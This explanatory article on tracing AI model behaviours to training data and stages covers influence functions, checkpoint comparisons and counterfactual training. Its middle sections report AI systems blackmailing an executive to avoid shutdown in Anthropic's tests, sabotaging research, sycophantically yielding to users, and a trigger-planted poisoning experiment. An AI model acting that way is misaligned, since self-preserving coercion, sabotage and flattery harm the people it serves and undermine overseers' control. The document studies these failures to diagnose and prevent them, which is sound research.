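# Attributing learned AI behaviours to training data and objectives

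## What it means to trace a behaviour to its training

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to the behaviour of a trained AI model. It is part of a wider effort to explain where learned behaviour comes from, which also covers the scores and stages of training that shaped the model. Most current work concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers in such a model until its output fits a vast collection of text and, later, a set of scores. The way the model answers a question, turns down a request or flatters its user results from this process rather than from rules that someone wrote, and some of the resulting behaviour may be unwanted.

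In the 1970s, statisticians developed influence functions, a method for estimating how a fitted model would change if one observation were removed. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied the method to deep learning in 2017.

### How training works

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every stage of training. The smaller Olmo 3 model has seven billion parameters.

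Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For text prediction, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) give the standard form of the goal, which is to find the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$.

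$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Nobody can solve this directly for billions of parameters, so training proceeds by small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch $B_t$ of examples and works out the gradient, the direction and size of the change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest. Then it moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

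$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Working systems also keep running averages of past gradients, which smooth the path. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text in batches of about 4 million, or nearly one and a half million steps.

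Pretraining produces a text predictor. Further training stages turn it into an assistant, and both the data and the objective change during this process. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a variant that reasons at length before it answers.

| Stage | Data | What each step pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | Higher probability for the token that came next |
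| Midtraining and long-context extension | 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code and question answering, then 50 billion with many long documents | The same |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 2.27 million prompts with responses to imitate, largely the work of other models | Higher probability for the tokens of the response |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response | A wider gap in favour of the chosen response |
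| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Roughly 100,000 prompts, to which the model writes its own responses | A higher expected score |

Reinforcement learning uses a score, or reward signal, in place of example text. The score can come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as a program that checks a sum. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the rule-based version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic verifier. Olmo 3's training used both verifiers and a language model judge.

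The effect of a response on a model depends on the training objective as well as the text, so tracing that effect requires knowing which objective was used. Ettinger and colleagues found that more supervised fine-tuning on responses from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made their own model worse. Performance improved when they instead paired Qwen3 32B's responses with much poorer ones from a model about one-fiftieth the size and used the pairs for preference training.

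### Why no record of causes survives

Training combines the effects of many examples in the same parameters, whereas a database stores each entry separately. One pretraining batch for the smaller Olmo 3 model holds about 500 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the training step uses the average of their gradients to update the same seven billion parameters. Nothing in the updated parameters shows which part of the change came from which sequence, and the next step changes many of the same parameters again.

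The order of training examples also complicates attribution. The gradient in the formula depends on $\theta_t$, the state of the model when it trains on the example, and every earlier step helped to set that state. The same paragraph would therefore affect the model differently at step one thousand than at step one million, and removing an early example slightly changes the starting point of every later step. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for studying the training process itself. They describe models as snapshots of time-evolving processes and note that data from later in training has more influence.

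Each training stage also builds on the one before it. In the training runs that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports for the earlier OLMo 2, midtraining starts from the pretrained model, fine-tuning from the midtrained model, preference training from the fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning from the preference-trained model. Reinforcement learning depends most closely on earlier training because the model generates the text it is trained on. As *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains, a program called the generator runs the model to produce rollouts (complete responses or episodes), and another called the trainer updates the model on them. A reward can only strengthen behaviour that appears in a rollout. If a model learns to flatter because flattery scored well, the reward is one cause, and whatever in the earlier data made the model flatter occasionally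 is another.

Olmo 3's developers published everything that went into the model, but even this complete record does not show what effect any input had. Learning this means comparing the model with one from a different training run, and usually that other run was never carried out.

### Support and cause

In this literature, "attribution" can mean finding a source that supports a model's answer or finding the training data that led the model to give it. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake for a newcomer to make. For example, a model asked for the diameter of the moon may answer "3,475 kilometers", and a NASA fact sheet gives the same figure. The fact sheet supports the answer but may have had no part in producing it, because the model could have learned the number from an encyclopedia, or NASA could have posted the sheet after training ended.

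The moon question comes from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which names the two meanings separately. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support an output, whether by matching it word for word, paraphrasing it or implying it. These sources need not be in the training data, and the same ones would count if a different model gave the same answer. Contributive attribution considers only training data, and measures how much a source mattered to this particular model by comparing it with the model that would have come from training on everything else.

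That comparison can use either the loss on the answer or the answer's meaning. If it uses meaning, a source contributed if the model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters".

In practice, too, the passages that support a prediction by stating the fact can differ from those that most influence it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages and searched them for the sources of its factual predictions. A classical keyword search, BM25, was better at finding passages that state the fact. It put one in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, against 51.5% for the team's own gradient-based method. The team then gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage and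 measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Passages from the keyword search raised it by 0.83% on average, and those from the gradient method by 2.11%. For the correct prediction that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the gradient method's top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra that mentions neither Munich nor Germany.

This is good evidence that a passage can support a fact without having much influence on the model, but weaker evidence about which passages the model first learned the fact from. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so by the end a passage containing that fact would change the model little. The extra step measures how much a passage would teach a model that already knows the fact, so even the passage it first learned the fact from could score close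 to zero.

A paper's title does not reliably show which meaning is intended. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, has "Training Data Attribution" in its subtitle, but its task is to rank the documents that best support a response. To make sure the true source was known, the researchers further pretrained their test models on 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects. In that setting, the documents that support a response should mostly be the ones that caused it. When a fact appears on thousands of web pages, a document can support a response without having caused it.

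### Three counterfactual questions

Contributive attribution always compares the real model with one that training would have produced under some change. The change has to be specified, and researchers use three that are easily confused. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) present all three together in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. Let $f(\theta)$ be a number that represents the behaviour, such as the probability that the model refuses a certain request.

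**Removal.** How would the behaviour differ if training had left out example $z$? Here $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after training without it, and the average runs over the chance elements of training:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)\right]$$

**Reweighting.** How fast does the behaviour change as $z$ counts for slightly more or less? Give $z$ the weight $1+\varepsilon$ in the loss, call the resulting parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$, and take the slope at zero:

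$$\left.\frac{\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

**Mixture replacement.** How would the behaviour differ if training had drawn on its sources in the proportions $w'$ instead of $w$?

$$f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$$

Removing a training example means reweighting it with $\varepsilon = -1$. Influence functions estimate the slope with respect to $\varepsilon$ and use it to approximate the effect of removal, because retraining a large model once for every example is infeasible.

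In a toy example of what can go wrong, a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and is trained on four documents, which state the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 8. Training with a squared-error loss sets $\theta$ to their average, 2. If the true answer is 1.5 and $f$ is the squared error against that answer, then $f = 0.25$ after training.

- Count the fourth document for a tenth less. The parameter drops to about 1.85 and the error falls to 0.12, so the document looks harmful. The slope is 1.5, and following it all the way to removal predicts an error of −1.25, which is impossible for a square.
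- Remove the document. The parameter drops to 0 and the error rises to 2.25, nine times what it was. Now the document looks indispensable.
- Replace it with a document that states the number 6. The parameter lands on 1.5 and the error vanishes.

All three answers are exact, but a developer who deleted the document because of the first answer would have made the model much worse.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothing, choosing one with a single best solution so that they could compute each quantity accurately. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of reweighting them, and approximation error did not cause the difference. Similarly, Bae and colleagues concluded that, for neural networks, most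 of the gap between influence estimates and the results of actual retraining arises because the two measure different things.

Even "removal" is ambiguous. It can mean reshuffling the data and training again without the example, or holding the actual run fixed and asking how the example affected that particular model. Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often conflates the two. The effect of replacement depends on the data put in, so a claim about a new mixture is incomplete unless it specifies that data. As a general rule, Matlin and colleagues write, "an estimate for one action does not license another".

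### What can count as a cause, and who asks

So far the unit traced has been a single training example, but it can be smaller or larger, and the choice can decide whether an investigation succeeds. Matlin and colleagues recount a case from 2025, in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a small model, Pythia-160M, to its training text. When they removed the 10% of documents with the highest scores, toxicity fell by a tenth at most. Removing half the documents cut toxicity by a third but noticeably damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Scoring by document worked poorly because each score combined toxic passages with common function words and stray odd tokens. When the team scored individual tokens instead, and penalised about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

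The unit above the document is the source or group, such as a website, an author or an artistic style. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, defines a group's influence by comparing the model with one trained on everything except that group. Adding up the members' individual scores will not give the same figure, because examples can duplicate one another or have opposite effects.

A behaviour can also be traced to a whole training stage. Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 77.9 on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, after fine-tuning, 75.9 after preference training and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. The gain came in the last stage, but the scores alone are not enough to identify what in that stage produced it. Within reinforcement learning, a behaviour might be traced to single rollouts or to the reward itself. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement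 learning to plant a behaviour and then looked for the rollouts responsible. The per-rollout results changed from one random seed to the next, so a single run could not establish which rollouts were responsible. The reward is a scoring rule, so it contains no text to search.

The sensible unit of attribution is one that the person asking can act on. Developers who want to repair a fault need to know whether deleting documents, reweighting a source or rewriting a reward will work. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, planted training examples made a model give wrong answers to 80.9% of the prompts that contained a trigger in the right context. Deleting the tenth of the data that the best attribution method ranked highest and retraining cut the rate to about 5%, but faults that nobody planted are seldom concentrated in so little of the data.

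Auditors and lawyers often need both kinds of attribution. Worledge and colleagues point out that, for a machine-drafted legal document, corroborative sources show whether the draft follows local law, and contributive sources show which documents it borrowed from. Paying authors for their share is even more demanding, because whenever the method misses a source, its author goes unpaid.

Researchers who study how models generalise ask, in the words of Biderman and colleagues, "why did the model develop this behavior?" They need more than a list of documents, because they want to know what the documents have in common, which is not always the obvious feature. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus minus every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked which sentences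 the attribution methods identified as influential. These sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. A developer who deletes only the examples that visibly display a fault may therefore leave part of its cause in the training data.

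## Measuring the behaviour and finding the stage of training where it arose

Tracing a behaviour to its cause requires measuring it, rather than relying on an impression such as "the model flatters its users". An investigator fixes a set of prompts, the settings under which the model runs, and a rule for deciding which responses show the behaviour, then counts those responses. Repeating the count on checkpoints from earlier in training shows when the behaviour became more or less common, and comparing models trained with one stage skipped or changed gives some idea of why.

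### From an impression to a rate

If $k$ of $n$ independent responses show the behaviour, the measured rate and its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) are

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The usual 95% margin is about two standard errors either way. Suppose a model misbehaves on 44 of 200 prompts and a retrained version misbehaves on 30 of another 200, so the rate falls from 22% to 15%. The standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, so the seven-point fall is only 1.8 standard errors, which is within that margin. Two identical models would differ by at least that much about one time in fourteen.

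Giving both models the same 200 prompts makes the comparison more precise, because differences in how strongly the prompts provoke the behaviour cancel out. Let $d_i$ be $-1$ if the misbehaviour stopped on prompt $i$, $+1$ if it started and $0$ otherwise. The standard error of the average change is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. If the misbehaviour stopped on 20 prompts and started on 6, the standard error is 2.5 points. The same seven-point fall is now 2.8 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these question-by-question differences and their standard errors.

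The formulas assume that prompts are independent, but test sets often include several wordings of one question or several responses to one prompt. If the 200 prompts were 40 questions in five wordings each, and the model always treated the five alike, the true standard error would be 2.2 times the calculated one. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, the corrected standard error can be more than three times the one that developers usually report.

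*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a fuller procedure. One of its tests measures whether a model declines to expand its own resources or influence, using 30 questions in six wordings each. Each model answers every wording twice, and any difference between its two sets of answers is noise, typically about three points. Kaplan then calculates the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, because a report of "no change" means little without this figure. It equals 2.8 standard errors, which was about 3 points for a model that already gave the good answer 95% of the time and between 6.5 and 11 points for models with more variable answers.

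The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the measured difference. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared them with a model fine-tuned on correct advice only. Comparing them with the original model would have mixed up the effect of harmful advice with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone seemed to lower one model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 87% to 79%, although with 35 questions that difference was within the noise.

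His most surprising result was that the measured effect of harmful training data depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. Qwen3.5-9B reasons at length by default, but operators can switch this off. After fine-tuning on data that was 75% harmful, it gave the good answer 30 points less often than the baseline with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points less often with reasoning on, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who tested only the default setting would have concluded that the harmful data had no effect.

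### Comparing checkpoints

The largest survey of this kind is by Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, who followed one behaviour through 741 checkpoints of 30 openly released models. Sycophancy, as they define it, is yielding to a user's opinion or objection when the user has offered no new evidence. In each trial the user describes an action and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. In one, the narrator has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same place. The user then disagrees, and the model gives a second verdict. The score is

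$$S = P(\text{abandons verdict} \mid \text{user disagrees}) - P(\text{abandons verdict} \mid \text{neutral remark})$$

The second term, the baseline, can be large. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a remark that put no pressure on it. If the baseline were not subtracted, much of the measured sycophancy would be inconsistency.

Olmo 3's score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 between that point and step 2,000 of midtraining, when data containing instructions entered the mix. Apertus 8B's score stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already sycophantic at its first public checkpoint. In most of these models, sycophancy was present before post-training began, although researchers often attribute it to preference training. Post-training changed the score by a median of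 only 0.11, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

Two assistants built on the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded very differently to the peanut story. The user's disagreement raised the chance of dropping the verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, and from 49% to 60% in Meta's own version. The questions on which a released model yielded most were hard to predict from its pretraining checkpoints. For models that went through supervised fine-tuning, they were usually easy to predict from the checkpoint after preference training. The pattern of sycophancy across questions therefore arose at a different stage of training from the average amount.

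A jump between two checkpoints shows that something in that interval changed the measured rate. It does not identify which ingredient was responsible, because the data, the objective and the length of training usually change together. Huang and Cai say that they "localize changes without isolating a causal ingredient". The stage may also have exposed a tendency the model already had rather than created the behaviour.

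*The One-Word Census* (2026) describes a case where fine-tuning seems to have exposed a preference the models already had. When asked for one-word answers, 105 language models tended to converge on the same words. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, most of this convergence appeared with supervised fine-tuning, though part of the increase was an artefact, because a model fresh from pretraining may not answer the question at all. The pretrained models already ranked those words highly. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, fine-tuning raised the leading answer's share of the candidates' total probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

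A stage can also matter without producing a jump in the rate of a behaviour. If a model picks up a tendency in pretraining and safety training doesn't change it, the rate stays flat across the stage that was supposed to remove it. Calling this a failure to suppress the behaviour assumes that some other version of the stage would have worked, which checkpoints from a single run cannot show. Later stages can also obscure where a behaviour arose. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that Tülu 3 had picked up from its fine-tuning data and found that preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict.

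### Branches that skip or change a stage

Researchers test whether a stage was needed for a behaviour to arise by going back to the checkpoint before it and training a second model along a different route. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained three copies of one pretraining checkpoint: one with reinforcement learning alone, one with supervised fine-tuning alone, and one with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The first two copies differ in their objective, and the first and third differ in whether fine-tuning preceded reinforcement learning.

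Branches can differ in unintended ways too. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested whether RLVR or fine-tuning changed models' language more, training three base models by both methods with five random seeds each. The fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models were better at the task, so any difference in language might have been a by-product of better performance. The study therefore also compared checkpoints with similar scores.

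Even a comparison that changes only one stage of training can mislead when a behaviour depends on both pretraining and fine-tuning. Suppose pretrained model A has a latent habit that only fine-tuning set X brings out. A trained on X shows the habit in 40% of responses, but replacing A with model B, X with set Y, or both lowers the rate to 5%. An investigator who replaced only the model or only the fine-tuning set would attribute the habit to that stage alone.

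The remedy is to try every combination of pretrained model and instruction set. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination. They then measured a profile of 32 bias scores for each resulting model. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage it would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it would be more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

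They then tested whether the profiles grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction set, using the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction set 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Some individual biases also depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction set. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 on one form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After the team swapped the instruction sets, most models built on OLMo still scored below zero and most built on T5 still scored above it.

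Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. That is probably right for these models, but a silhouette score of 0.104 indicates weak grouping, and the design favoured pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in data, whereas the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned in full, which answers part of this objection. Still, a stage will seem to matter more when researchers compare very different versions of it. "Pretraining" here also covers everything about the pretrained model, so the result does not show which text was responsible.

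### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed in tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen leading models in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in as many as 96% of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The scenario was contrived, and Anthropic's original study, *Agentic misalignment*, reports no sign of such behaviour in real use. It also notes that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test.

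Models from several companies behaved this way, which suggests a shared cause. It is hard to tell which one, because the models were trained on much of the same internet text, went through broadly similar post-training, and were tested in the same scenario.

Anthropic published its own inquiry in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, began with three hypotheses:

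1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding such behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a bad generalisation from other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect.

They now think the third is "largely responsible". When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data was ordinary chats, while in the blackmail scenario the model works alone with access to tools.

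In a related scenario, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate under its own name was still high. The researchers think safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character, so under another name the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. This supports the idea of a fallback, but it does not show which texts taught the model how the story should go.

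The other evidence came from changing the training. The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and resists it. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime), misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they regenerated the responses so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of chats in which a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times the size.

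In a separate experiment, the team tried to change the expectations themselves. They trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs, then gave it a short round of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The 65% and the 22% come from different models and different tests, so they do not form a single series with the original 96%.

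The results support the third hypothesis. They are fairly strong evidence that better safety data could have prevented much of the misbehaviour, so the old data did leave a gap. They also count against the first hypothesis. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public post by Anthropic with the same title, describes running a scaled-down version of the company's post-training on a smaller model. The misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas a reward that encouraged it should have increased it.

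The case against the second hypothesis is weaker. The scaled-down run concentrated on alignment data, and the reinforcement learning in the longer study used only environments that target harmlessness. If training on coding or other capabilities had caused the problem, a run that mostly left out that training would not have revealed the cause. A direct test would repeat the full post-training with and without the capabilities environments, but neither post reports one.

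The evidence on where the fallback behaviour came from is weaker still. Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they added good stories and never removed bad ones. In terms of the three counterfactual questions, they tested a new mixture, while their claim about science fiction concerns removal. Their results don't establish the source of the behaviour, because new training can outweigh a tendency wherever it came from.

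*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection ("hyperstition" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about). The post offers two other explanations that fit the same data. The model may have drawn on the many stories in which *people* blackmail each other, cast itself as the disgruntled employee, and used the affair because the plot plainly invited it. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many good stories could have overwhelmed either the influence of those human stories or the drive for power. A commenter replied that the stories still had an effect after standard post-training, so expectations from pretraining matter and the proposed mechanism is plausible. That seems right, but it supports pretraining in general as a source, not stories about evil robots in particular.

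Anthropic's statement on X blamed portrayals of evil AI more strongly than the research post did, and news headlines blamed them more strongly still. The research post treats gaps in safety training as the main finding and science fiction as a likely background cause. In the X statement, reproduced in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed the "original source" was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It also said that post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better, which the headlines left out. The Next Web reported in its headline that Claude learned to blackmail "by reading stories about evil AI", though its article adds that the explanation may be incomplete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026)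 also blamed fiction. A reader of the headlines would want to filter the pretraining text, but the research post gives more reason to fix the safety data.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. How much this shows depends on the prompts used in the evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on scenarios built like the test, yet it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Once developers train a model on prompts that resemble a test, they need a new test to measure its wider tendency to misbehave.

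### Varying what a model reads about AI

An experiment published a few months earlier, on much smaller models, comes closer to the missing removal test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove the roughly 9% of pretraining data that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-humans as evil, and replaced it with other web text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

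The team then tested each model on thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one misaligned. They wrote synthetic documents to match one group of questions and held back a second group to see whether any effect would carry over to it.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
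|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, which is direct evidence for part of what Anthropic suspected. But the filter removed far more than science fiction, including neutral discussion and safety research, so the experiment doesn't show how much fiction alone contributes. A model trained on almost no text about AI still made misaligned choices on nearly a third of the matched questions, so some of the behaviour must have another source, which could be stories about people or random guessing. Guessing is a serious possibility because random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, and the models at 45% and 51% may have had little consistent preference either way.

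Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, so the success of an added story is weak evidence about how much harm the old stories did. Extra documents about misaligned AI made no difference on the held-back questions.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one with extra good examples 9%, so the good examples still had an effect after this training. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text, although it had done worse before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a behaviour often in pretraining may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, anyone who measured only the pretrained models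 would have wrongly concluded that the bad examples made the finished model worse.

Each version took about 20,000 hours of H100 processor time to train, so the team trained only one of each. Their error bars therefore show how much the results vary across eight prompt formats, not how much they would vary if the same model were trained again. Variation between training runs could explain a rise from 45% to 51%, but is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%.

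## Scoring training examples with gradients

Retraining, as Tice and colleagues did, takes too much compute to repeat for millions of documents, so investigators estimate each document's effect from an existing model. Most of their methods use gradients and start from the reweighting question. For simple models, calculus gives the exact answer. For language models, the exact calculation takes far too much compute, so practical methods approximate it and differ mainly in which parts they leave out.

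### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, set out the derivation on which most later work relies. It starts from the average training loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$ and the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise it. Giving one example $z$ the weight $1+\varepsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N} L(z, \theta)$$

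At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, so for every small $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N} \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The term $\nabla J$ changes only because the parameters move, so it contributes the Hessian, $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^\star)$, times the rate at which they move. The other term contributes the example's own gradient:

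$$H \, \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{N} \nabla L(z, \theta^\star) = 0 \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^\star)$$

This is how the parameters respond to the example. The behaviour under investigation, $f(\theta)$, is usually the loss or log-probability of one particular response, which the literature calls the query. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the product of the query's gradient and the movement of the parameters. Removing the example means $\varepsilon = -1$, which flips the sign:

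$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta^\star) \approx \frac{1}{N} \, \nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^\star)$$

The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry gives how fast the slope of the loss along one parameter changes as another parameter moves, so together the entries describe how sharply the loss curves upwards around the minimum. A single example's push on the parameters moves them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves sharply, because there the other training examples hold them in place. Multiplying the push by the inverse Hessian gives how far the parameters would move.

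Leaving out the inverse Hessian can reverse the result. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and asked which training images helped it recognise a particular test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful, because the classifier treated them as very different from the test image.

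The derivation relies on three assumptions. Training must have reached a minimum, so that the slope of the loss is zero. The minimum must be unique, with the loss curving upwards in every direction, so that the Hessian has an inverse. The change must also be small, because the formula estimates the effect of removing an example by extrapolating linearly. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression model that classified all ten digits, which meets the first two conditions. The predicted effects of removing single images closely matched the effects of retraining without them.

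Large language models do not meet these conditions, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point and many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the Hessian with a substitute that has no negative curvature, and adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the substitute can always be inverted. The resulting score estimates something slightly different, namely what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit the example a little better while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the other data close to what they were. It describes the finished model and nearby parameter settings, and gives little information about the path that training took.

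### A worked example

A model with a single parameter $t$ shows where the formula goes wrong even when training has reached a unique minimum. The training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(t-z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $t = 4$.

The formula for predicting the effect of removing the 10 uses the Hessian and the gradient of the 10's loss. The Hessian is 1 because each of the four losses has a second derivative of 1. The gradient at $t=4$ is $4 - 10 = -6$. The predicted change in $t$ is therefore $\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives $t = 2$, an actual change of $-2$.

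A query with target 5 has loss $\frac{1}{2}(t-5)^2$. Removing the 10 raises this loss from 0.5 to 4.5, a change of $+4$. The query's gradient at $t = 4$ is $-1$, so the formula predicts a change of $(-1) \times (-1.5) = +1.5$, which has the right sign but is less than half the actual change.

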